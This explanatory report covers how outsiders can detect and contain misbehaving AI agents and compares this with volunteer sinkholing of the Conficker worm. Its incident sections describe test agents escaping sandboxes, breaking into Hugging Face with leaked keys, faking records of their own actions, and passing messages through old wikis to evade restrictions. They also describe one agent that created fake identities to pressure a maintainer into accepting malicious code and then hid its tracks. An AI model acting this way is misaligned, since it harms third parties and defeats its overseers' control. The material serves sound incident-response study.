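# Outside researchers and the containment of misbehaving AI systems

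## What containment means and who is able to do it

In computer security, containment means stopping an incident from spreading or doing further harm before anyone has removed its cause. A hospital that finds malicious software on one computer will usually disconnect that computer first and work out afterwards how the software got in. The same idea applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that start doing harm while people are using or testing them. It has become a practical matter because of AI agents, which are AI models run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that they take actions as well as produce text. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answers do little until somebody acts on them, an agent can do harm before anyone reads about what it did.

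TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that between July 21 and August 5, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models being tested had got into other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One incident Anthropic disclosed had gone undetected for months.

The people affected by these incidents did not work for the companies whose models caused them. An outside researcher is a person or group that studies or responds to an AI system without working for, or taking direction from, its developer or its operator (whoever runs the system and sets its task). How much outside researchers can do to contain a system depends mostly on where it runs and who controls what it needs to keep running.

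### What counts as misbehavior

An AI system can misbehave because the model pursues its task by unauthorized means, because a user misuses it, or because an attacker has taken it over.

In October 2026, three US agencies formally defined the case in which an AI system uses unauthorized means. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) call the systems concerned "super intelligence", or SI. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has placed on them, whether or not the operator spelled those limits out. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it.

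An agent can meet that definition without breaking out of anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The test environment worked as intended, but the agents had wider access than their task required, and they used it.

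In misuse, a person causes the harm by asking a model for help with something like fraud or an intrusion, and the model does what they ask. The person often uses a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request.

In a takeover, an agent follows instructions from someone with no authority to give them. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent will read. CyberScoop reported that government guidance on agents warns about it. To keep directing the agent, the attacker also needs what security professionals call command and control, meaning the servers, domains or services used to direct infected machines or agents. The term is familiar from botnets, which are sets of infected computers controlled by an attacker.

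Officials have started to plan for these causes separately. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST proposed one line of work on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. The distinction is much less useful to a company whose server is under attack. The company sees logins and traffic, and its first steps are the same whatever the cause. The cause starts to matter when someone chooses a remedy. Suspending an account stops a misuser, at least until that person opens another one. Cutting a command channel may stop a captured agent, but it won't stop an agent that is taking its own task too far.

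AI systems can also cause harm without any hacking. NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorized financial transactions and unauthorized control of physical machinery as examples of control incidents. For this reason, people who study AI systems use the word "flaw" for any behavior or weakness that can cause harm, whether or not it is a security vulnerability.

### The stages of an incident

The response to an incident moves through detection, diagnosis, containment, removal of the cause, and recovery. These stages come from ordinary cybersecurity, where the standard American reference is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The previous edition, from 2012, grouped containment, removal and recovery into a single phase. Responders then usually finished within a day or two, but recovery now often takes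 weeks or months, and temporary containment may have to hold for much of that time.

**Detection** is open to outsiders, who are sometimes the first to notice an incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend that every organization give third parties a way to report possible incidents, for example when one of the organization's machines is attacking theirs. They add that a service provider can compare events across its customers and so may notice an attack before any single customer does. NIST, NSA and CISA apply the advice to AI, asking organizations that train or test agents to set up channels for reports from affected third parties. The federal guidance is voluntary, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Outside reports still seem necessary. Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling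 Them* that containment requires detection, and that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

**Diagnosis** means establishing what happened, in what order, and why. A victim has its own server logs but not the instructions the agent received, the text the model wrote between actions, or the operator's records. Even people who have those records can struggle. The agencies whose guidance CyberScoop covered warned that agents' logs are hard to parse and that a failing agent may delete audit trails. An outside researcher with ordinary access to the same model can try to reproduce the behavior, but success shows only that the model is capable of it, not that it caused the incident.

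Containment takes less knowledge than diagnosis, but it requires control over something the AI system needs. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) emphasizes the infrastructure that a system depends on, and considers the system contained if it can no longer operate freely, even if it survives. A choke point is a component that a misbehaving system depends on and that somebody can switch off or take over. Gruetzemacher is writing about catastrophes, and the proposed measures go as far as shutting down networks and power supplies, which only governments could order. The incidents of summer 2026 were far smaller, but the same reasoning applies to them, and the choke point may be a single password.

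Acting at once can mean losing evidence, so responders sometimes let an intruder carry on inside a monitored environment. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous because the intruder may reach other systems in the meantime, and they advise talking to the legal department first. An outside researcher who is quietly watching a rogue agent faces the same choice, often with no legal department to ask.

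**Removal of the cause** is mostly beyond outsiders. With ordinary malware, it means deleting the software, disabling the breached accounts and fixing the vulnerability. If the cause is how a model was trained, there may be no file to delete. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists retraining the model and rolling it back to an earlier version known to be safe, both of which are jobs for the provider. Skipping this stage is risky. Gruetzemacher observes that lifting containment too early restores the conditions that existed before it, and that a system working against its controllers might leave dormant copies behind.

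**Recovery** falls to whoever owns the damaged systems. A victim can restore its systems from clean backups and change its passwords. The agent's operator decides when the agent may run again, and NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to verify and strengthen containment first.

### Finding, reporting and intervening

Outsiders can help by finding a flaw, reporting it, or intervening in a live system, and a single case can involve all three. AISI's tests included an agent's attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to persuade a maintainer to approve code. Suppose a volunteer on such a project spots the attempt. Finding means working out that the code is malicious and that an AI agent probably sent it. Reporting means telling the code-hosting site and the model's developer. Intervening means changing what the live agent can do.

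Interventions vary widely. The volunteer can reject the code and block the account, and hardly anyone would object, because protecting the project is up to the volunteer. The volunteer could also break into the server where the agent runs and shut it down, but that server belongs to somebody else, possibly a hospital, and the volunteer cannot foresee the consequences.

Permission to do one of these things does not extend to the others. A safe harbor, for instance, is a promise or legal rule that good-faith research will not be punished, but one that covers testing a model does not allow anyone to take over an agent. Reporting has its own problems. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe researchers who are unsure what to report, when, and to whom. Many tell nobody. Others tell only one developer, even though similar systems often share the same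 flaw, so other affected companies don't learn about it.

The word "reporting" also has a narrower official use. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, uses "incident reporting" only for formal notices to a government body, and "information sharing" for the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A hobbyist's email to a developer is reporting only in the everyday sense.

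### Who holds the levers

Who can stop a model depends on where it runs. Many developers keep their models' trained parameters, or weights, on computers they own or rent, and customers send requests over the internet. Some agents run on a customer's machines. The customer then controls the agent's tools and passwords and the software that repeatedly calls the model, but the model itself often still runs on the developer's servers. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot switch it off.

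| Who holds the lever | Developer serves the model | Agent runs on a customer's machines | Anyone runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Suspend the account or withdraw the model: stops every step that needs the model | Cut off access to the model: stops the agent unless it can switch to another | No lever over copies people have already downloaded |
| Cloud or hosting company | Shut down the developer's rented servers: stops the model for everyone it serves from there | Suspend the customer's rented machines: stops the agent if it runs there | Suspend the rented machines: stops the copies on them |
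| Operator | End the session or disable the application: stops this use of the model | Kill the process and disconnect its tools: stops this agent | Kill the process: stops this copy |
| Credential issuer | Revoke keys and passwords: closes the accounts they open, while the agent keeps running | Same | Same |
| Domain registrar | Suspend a web address: cuts traffic that relies on that name | Same | Same |
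| Affected third party | Block traffic, close accounts, refuse submissions: protects its own systems | Same | Same |

The developer has the most power over a model it serves itself. *AI Security Priorities* lists options for a provider that include revoking access, isolating the servers that run the model and restricting what agents can do. Withdrawing a model also cuts off every customer who was using it properly, and it can come too late. If an agent has already set up a scheduled job on someone's server, that job keeps running after the model stops answering. This is one reason NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to map and restrict the ways an agent could persist.

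When an agent runs on a customer's machines, the operator is best placed to stop it. Part of the response can be automated. *AIR* (2026) presents a framework that builds checks, containment, recovery and removal of the cause into the agent's own loop. All this depends on the operator wanting to stop the agent, so it can't be relied on when the operator is the one misusing it.

The bottom half of the table is the same in every column. A credential issuer (the email provider or code host that gave the agent its login) can close an account without knowing which model is behind it. A registrar, which sells the right to use a web address, can suspend the address or help defenders point it at a sinkhole, a server they control that receives the traffic instead. The owner of a forgotten website may also be able to help. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan,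 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. Whoever ran that wiki could have closed the channel without any access to the model.

Each of these measures blocks only one route, however, and an agent with several accounts can use another. Containing an open-weight model depends mostly on these measures, because the only others who can act are the hosting company and an operator who may be unknown or hostile. If the operator runs a copy on their own hardware, there is no hosting company to act, which leaves only the operator.

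A party that is able to contain an incident may not have agreed to do so. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organizations authorize their internet and cloud providers in advance to contain certain incidents automatically, under a contract that states the limits of the provider's authority. Responsibilities for AI incidents are less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the things that still need to be clarified.

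### Who the outsiders are

Academics work methodically and usually publish their findings, but they tend to work more slowly than an incident unfolds. Nonprofit evaluators mainly test models, often with the developer's cooperation, so they may see more than the public does but be less free to discuss it. Security firms have staff on call and know whom to contact at a hosting company, but they also have obligations to clients. A hobbyist may notice something the other groups miss but have no employer to pay for a lawyer. Victims become responders when an incident affects their own machines, and they are usually the only outsiders who start with both evidence and a way to intervene.

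Whether an organization is an outsider depends on the incident. AISI is independent of the companies whose models it tests, but it was the operator in its 122 runs, so it could stop the agents itself.

"Independent" can mean several things. Longpre and Appel sort evaluators by contract: in-house staff, contracted outsiders, and researchers with no contract. That is a sensible start, but it doesn't separate employment, payment and permission to publish, which don't always go together. A professor might take a developer's grant and keep full freedom to publish. A firm hired by a victim has no obligations to the developer, but may be unable to speak publicly because its client wants silence. Someone who collects a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw within a stated scope, is not an employee but may have accepted confidentiality terms to get the money.

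How much a researcher's funding and freedom to publish matter depends on the job. Funding affects how far others should trust a finding that suits whoever paid for it. Freedom to publish matters most when a flaw affects many systems, because a researcher under a confidentiality agreement can help one company contain an incident but may be barred from warning others.

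## What outsiders saw and did in the agent incidents of 2026

Enough is publicly known about three of the 2026 incidents to work out who noticed what, and when. In all three, the agents were being trained or tested, not used by customers. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was also on sale to the public, but the testers ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

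In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. They exploited flaws in that server to get onto the internet.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions, found login keys that its users had left public, and used them to get in. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR with Redwood Research.

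Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, the first on July 9 and the last on July 13. It published those figures in its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which is excerpted in skybrian-links' link blog post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11 through 13. The two accounts are consistent if the agents spent the first two days preparing, partly on other people's machines. On July 9, for example, they took over an application that someone was running on Modal, a cloud service, and later worked from there.

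| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | – | Agents reach the internet from the test environment |
| July 9–13 | Agents prepare and carry out the intrusion | Nobody connects the tests with an outside attack |
| July 16 | Discloses the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it | – |
| July 17 | – | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
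| July 19 | – | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the test environment |
| July 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds the matching credentials, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| July 21 | – | Says publicly that its models were responsible |
| July 23–29 | Publishes its technical timeline | Shuts down the research models and locks away their weights |

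Hugging Face was the first to notice the agents, while defending its own servers rather than looking for misbehaving AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says staff had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", after the agents had moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company also says it has improved its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters.

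By July 16, Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack's sequence of events with an open-weight model, after hosted models had refused its forensic queries. It had concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible but could not tell whose it was.

To contain the intrusion, staff closed the paths through which a malicious dataset had run code, removed the attacker's footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. They revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. They also tightened the rules on what could run on their clusters, and brought in outside forensic specialists and the police.

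It is hard to say how much this helped stop the attack, because many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12 for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face's measures certainly blocked access to its own systems, but they did nothing at the source, where ExploitGym was still running a week later.

A different attack, on OpenAI's own research infrastructure, finally alerted the company. On July 19, while agents were breaking in, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on another company's service. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in there. One of the software developer Simon Willison's favorite details of the story was that OpenAI found out it was the attacker by trying to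 warn the victim. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account, and it took evidence from both companies to establish the link.

OpenAI could then do far more than Hugging Face could. In the first hours of July 20, its responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents were using to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. The responders also blocked ExploitGym from running, cut outbound connections and removed Artifactory from the test environment. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload using that family of research models and locked down the weights. It had missed one version, which it found and shut down on July 29, so even with full access to its own systems, it needed more than a week to find everything that was running.

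OpenAI had also passed up earlier chances to intervene. On May 26 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on the package server, along with internet access that the company had not allowed. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after heavy agent traffic had knocked the server out, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it. Cyber testing resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

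The Office of Representative Casar complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had let evaluations continue after both the June and July alerts. The July response did include a short stop, but the general criticism is fair. If Hugging Face had spotted the first probing on July 9 and somehow traced it to OpenAI, its email would have reached a company that had investigated the same test twice and decided both times to continue. The email might still have persuaded OpenAI to stop, because a victim's complaint is evidence of harm outside the company, which the internal alerts were not.

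### The maintainer who refused the code

Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had told the agents to break into a simulated network, given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Its *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

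One Mythos 5 agent caused most of the trouble. It proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

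The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. Suspicious code from a pushy stranger was reason enough for both to be cautious, so neither needed to know that the stranger was an agent or that a government institute was running it. This kind of caution works against any attacker, but it depends on who happens to be reviewing that day. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

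The maintainer's refusal protected the project but did not stop the agent. AISI stopped it after its own security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network the agent was using to get around GitHub's restrictions. AISI does not mention a tip from outside. Staff began reviewing the activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

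GitHub helped with cleanup that a maintainer could not have done. The agent had left public messages telling other agents attempting the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents had found and used what it left. After AISI notified GitHub, the two worked together to remove this material and warn the users the model had contacted. The removal presumably took evidence out of public view. Outsiders now depend heavily on AISI's own account, although AISI says it intends to have METR review the case independently. The government did not make the institute's staff available for comment for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

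### The German wiki

Outsiders uncovered the wiki incident without help from the company responsible. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers. The researchers published their report on September 4, and Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

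*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how the researchers started their search by asking where an agent could write if it only had permission to read. By convention, the request a browser sends to fetch a page changes nothing on the site, but some old software accepts edits through such requests. The researchers asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to list such software, and its suggestions included UseModWiki, which DseWiki appears to run on.

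The agents had used the same quirk. They had timed research questions to answer and could look things up on the web but not post, so they left one another answers on the wiki, along with tips for getting around OpenAI's restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers think they were a separate group from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web and did not need to escape from a sandbox to reach it.

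The team had three reasons to suspect OpenAI. About half the agents had chosen names that suggested a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly. The visits were the strongest clue, because anyone can choose a username or rent a server from Azure. OpenAI confirmed its role soon after publication, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

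The wiki's moderator noticed the posts on June 2, nearly three months before the researchers found them, and treated them as spam, deleting pages one at a time in the evenings for six weeks. Business Today (2026) reported that at the busiest point the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. On June 19 the agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". They stopped editing on June 22, apart from a brief return in early July, but the cleanup took another five weeks.

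Deleting pages could not keep up with the agents' posting. Making the wiki read-only, or changing the software so that fetching a page could no longer edit one, would probably have closed this channel permanently. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Austria who provides the hosting and software for DseWiki and five other affected wikis, could have done this on several sites at once. But the agents were already using sites he had no connection to, and they had found another way past the restriction on posting.

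The wiki received visits from OpenAI's internet addresses on June 21 and 22, just as the activity died out. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from this and other evidence that the company knew about the incident before the attack on Hugging Face. The two people who spoke to Reuters said in early September that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago", which could mean later than June.

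Both accounts could be right. Engineers may have found and stopped the agents in June without senior staff hearing about it until later. Something similar happened with the message board on OpenAI's package server. OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the board's significance. The visits are therefore good evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew in June, though they are weak evidence of who it was. They also cast doubt on the premise of a question from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), which asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks. Somebody probably did notice, but the company did not tell the public or, it seems, the site. On September 9 Leitner said that OpenAI had still not been in touch.

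OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, but had followed the usual procedure for a security incident after the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web found some merit in this, since the deadlines in the European code of practice that OpenAI has signed cover serious security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' notes fits neither category well. OpenAI later filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

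Von Arx has argued that the Hugging Face attack would probably not have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident, but that seems too strong. The July agents escaped by a different route, and OpenAI had already seen them take over an internal server and paused the tests for no more than a couple of days. Public attention in June might have made the company more cautious, but nobody can say by how much.

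### What volunteers added

Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, posted links to more sites. Wiedermann-Möller had given the team's published data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord, soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

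Others were doing the same thing separately. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six sets of investigators. Some found strings of text from the German wiki that had been posted elsewhere at about the same time. Others followed usernames or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Their counts ranged from around 10 sites to 23. The sites included a high school chemistry wiki from 2008 and link shorteners run by two universities.

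Most of the investigators identified the same core set of sites. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because many of them were looking for matches with the same German wiki. Reuters could not verify every claim. Axios noted that most of the finds by Swarmchasers were a handful of posts each, and that volunteers could read what the agents had written but could not see who was running them.

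This method finds agents that write a lot in public. An agent that writes to public pages in a recognizable style, under a name like "OAIResearchMar26", is about as easy to trace as an agent can be, and outsiders still took until late August to do it. Part of the Hugging Face attack was also publicly visible, because the agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face to pass commands to the machines they had taken over. Nobody outside seems to have noticed at the time.

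The volunteers' work came too late to contain anything, because the wiki agents had gone quiet two months earlier, but it did get more information out of OpenAI. When the search for other sites began, the company had acknowledged only the German wiki. On September 16 it disclosed six more incidents and a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these were the first disclosures under a new framework. OpenAI had promised that framework days after the wiki story broke, so it is reasonable to give the researchers some credit.

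No outsider in these cases is known to have shut down a running agent. Hugging Face, the maintainer and the moderator each defended something of their own, and the people running the tests ended the runs. Three cases are too few to show how often outsiders are the first to notice an incident, especially since incidents that nobody noticed would be missing.

They are also an uncertain guide to released products. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, so a customer's agent may be much less likely to behave this way. If one did, outsiders could buy access to the same model and experiment with it. They could not do this with the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released it.

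### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Much of the press coverage called these agents rogue. Leitner, whose servers they had filled with notes, disagreed. Leitner told Reuters that the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up, but that the AI was only doing what people had created it to do, and that responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind it".

Much in the record supports this. AISI never told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet, and faulty instructions led some of them to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. OpenAI found that training had rewarded its research model for breaking into infrastructure it was not supposed to touch. Willison (2026) places responsibility for the AISI incident on the institute, as Leitner would, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies".

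The word is still partly accurate, since the wiki agents found a way to write when they only had permission to read. Casar's office pointed out that agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked records of their own actions and that none had alerted a human. An operator can be fully responsible for an agent that ignores its limits, so Leitner's objection is about who should answer for the damage.

A more practical problem for outsiders is that "rogue" suggests nobody is in charge of the agent, which might tempt a volunteer to try to stop it directly. All of these agents had an operator who could end the run. At AISI, ending the run took less than an hour once somebody had seen the alert.

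## How volunteers have used sinkholes against malware

Outsiders have been better at stopping malware than they were at stopping the AI agents of 2026. In 2009 and again in 2017, people with no authority over the attackers or the infected computers held back a worm (malware that copies itself from one computer to another) after it had spread around the world. They took over domain names that the worm relied on. These people were volunteers only in a loose sense. Most worked for security or internet companies, and some were doing something close to their ordinary jobs, but nobody had obliged them to help.

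### How an infected machine finds its controller

An infected computer is of little use to an attacker until it can receive orders. Home and office networks usually refuse connections from strangers, so most malware makes the infected computer contact the attacker instead:

1. The malware picks a domain name, such as example.com, from a list in its code or by calculation.
2. The computer looks up the name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, to get the numerical address of a server.
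3. If nobody has registered the name, the lookup fails and the malware tries another. If somebody has, the computer connects to that owner's server.
4. The server sends back instructions or new software.
5. In better-made malware, the computer first checks a digital signature, so that it accepts orders only from the malware's author.

Attackers could write a server's numerical address into the malware, but defenders would then only need to block that address. Malware that uses a domain name is harder to cut off because the name's owner can point it at a new server at any time. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives this as the reason that Conficker, a large worm, used names. Piscitello worked for the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system.

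Fixed domain names have a similar weakness. Botnets had typically used a few dozen of them, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. Defenders who found the names in the code could get them all blocked.

Attackers responded with domain-generation algorithms. Every copy of the malware runs the same calculation, usually starting from the date, so all copies produce the same list of random-looking domain names, with a different list each day. The attacker runs the calculation in advance and registers a name from an upcoming list. If defenders get that name shut down, the infected machines will try a new list the next day. Grooten (2017) points out in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* that this lets attackers keep control of their malware even after losing all their servers.

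But the malware has to contain the calculation, so anyone with a copy can work it out. Defenders can then produce the lists for future days. They can register a name before the attacker does and point it at a sinkhole, or ask the registry (the organization that runs every name with a given ending, such as .com) to block its registration. They have to do this for every name on each day's list, because the attacker needs only one that works.

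### What a sinkhole gives defenders

While defenders hold all the domain names, the attacker cannot use them to command the infected machines. The machines keep connecting to the sinkhole, and defenders can see the internet address each connection comes from. They can use these addresses to estimate the size of the botnet and to tell internet providers which customers' computers need cleaning. Defenders could sometimes also send commands to the machines, but this is more intrusive and raises its own legal problems.

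The estimates are rough because sinkholes count IP addresses, not computers. An office may share one address, and a laptop may use several in a week. A year after Conficker appeared, sinkholes were recording connections from about 6 million addresses by computers infected with its early versions, and The Rendon Group could only estimate that between 5 and 13 million computers were infected.

The data also needs protecting. Someone could use a list of infected machines to attack them again, and the list has commercial value to a firm selling cleanup services.

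A sinkhole leaves the malware on the infected computer, usually along with the security hole that let it in. If the defenders stop controlling the domain names, the attacker can start again.

The Srizbi botnet was one of the world's largest sources of spam in late 2008. Its operators lost their control servers when the authorities took them down at a hosting facility, McColo. The security firm FireEye, working with Microsoft, the registry operator Verisign and others, then registered the domain names that the infected machines would try next. FireEye stopped after about two weeks because of the cost, and the operators regained control. But its sinkhole had identified about 100,000 infected computers, and FireEye kept contacting internet providers in the hope of getting some cleaned. Cleaning a computer had a more lasting effect than blocking a name, because someone had to pay for new names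 every day.

### How the Conficker Working Group formed

Conficker appeared on November 21, 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw it used. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009.

The first version, Conficker A, generated 250 domain names a day under five endings, including .com and .org, and tried the list every three hours. Conficker B, which followed on December 29, generated its own 250 names under eight endings and could also spread through USB drives and weak passwords. Nobody knew what the botnet was for, or whether one person or several had created it.

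At first, researchers registered the domain names one at a time, at their own expense. One small company, Support Intelligence, was soon registering 500 a day, as many as the two versions of the malware generated together. Other firms contributed, but according to Piscitello, the arrangement depended on a single person and everyone could see it was unsustainable.

In late January 2009, Support Intelligence asked ICANN for financial relief. Microsoft separately approached Neustar, the registry operator for .biz, and Neustar's Rodney Joffe asked ICANN to waive its fees for Conficker names. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed. On January 28 the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks botnets, set up a mailing list for a small group who nearly all knew each other.

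Many of the volunteers were in Atlanta the following week for a conference on domain name system security, which ICANN had planned before the working group was conceived. The three companies that ran the five domain endings used by Conficker A were also there, and they volunteered to block the names. China's registry, which ran the .cn ending used by Conficker B, agreed soon afterward, although the group had worried about asking. By February 12, when Microsoft announced the partnership and a $250,000 reward for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction, the group held every domain name Conficker would use over the next ten days.

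The work was mostly clerical. Each day somebody generated the list, sent it to the registries and checked the results. Some names on the list already belonged to other people, and somebody had to check whether each was a legitimate site, an attacker's server or another researcher's sinkhole. One of the names due on March 13 belonged to Southwest Airlines, and traffic from millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed its website. The airline redirected that name to the group's sinkhole. The group and the registries also shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake and restored them when the owners complained.

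The registries did this without a court order or a regulator's approval. The Rendon Group calls it essential to containing the botnet, which seems right, but it also means that owners who lost their sites could rely only on the group's goodwill.

### From 250 names to 50,000

Conficker's author responded within weeks. A version that researchers found on February 16 could receive updates without contacting any of the listed names. Conficker C, which they identified in late February and early March, would generate 50,000 names a day from April 1, under more than 110 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. Infected machines could also find each other and pass on updates directly (peer-to-peer).

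Each machine would try only 500 of the 50,000 names. If it chose them at random, it would have a 1% chance of trying any given name, so an attacker who held one name would reach about 1% of the machines that day. The chance that a machine misses all of *k* names is about 0.99^*k*, so an attacker who held *k* names would reach a share of about 1 − 0.99^*k*. For 100 names, that is about 63%.

| Names the attacker holds | Share of the list defenders have blocked | Machines reached in a day |
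|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 63% |
| 500 | 99% | More than 99% |

Blocking 99% of the names would therefore have been almost useless against an attacker who registered the other 500. Defenders would have had to block all but 10 names to keep the attacker's daily reach below 10%.

Even one domain name was useful to the malware's operators. It would reach about 1% of infected machines in a day, and one new name a day would reach about 26% over 30 days. With a million machines infected, 1% is 10,000 machines, each of which could pass the update to others.

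A single mistake mattered more with the earlier versions, because each machine tried all 250 names on the list. One missed name could reach any infected machine that was online. In March 2009 the group missed some. The Rendon Group mentions two missed names, on March 10 and 17, in one part of its study and three in another, and attributes the lapses mainly to human error. Some machines had already switched to Conficker C on March 5, and more switched through the missed names, bringing the total to nearly a million.

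The group had less than three weeks to prepare for April 1. ICANN tried to reach more than 100 country registries, but some of its contact details were out of date or led to someone with no authority to act. Most registries agreed to help, though one accused ICANN of threatening it and others would not block names without a court order. Piscitello notes that with a new list every day, even one day's delay in court would hamper the response.

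Little happened on April 1. The Rendon Group reports that the defenders blocked all of that day's names, though this seems to conflict with its statement that a few registries believed the blocking would break their own countries' rules. A week later, the malware's author used the peer-to-peer channel, which blocking names could not disrupt, to send Conficker C machines a new version that installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. Some of the defenders had suspected all along that the 50,000 names were a decoy to keep them busy while the real danger lay in the peer-to-peer system.

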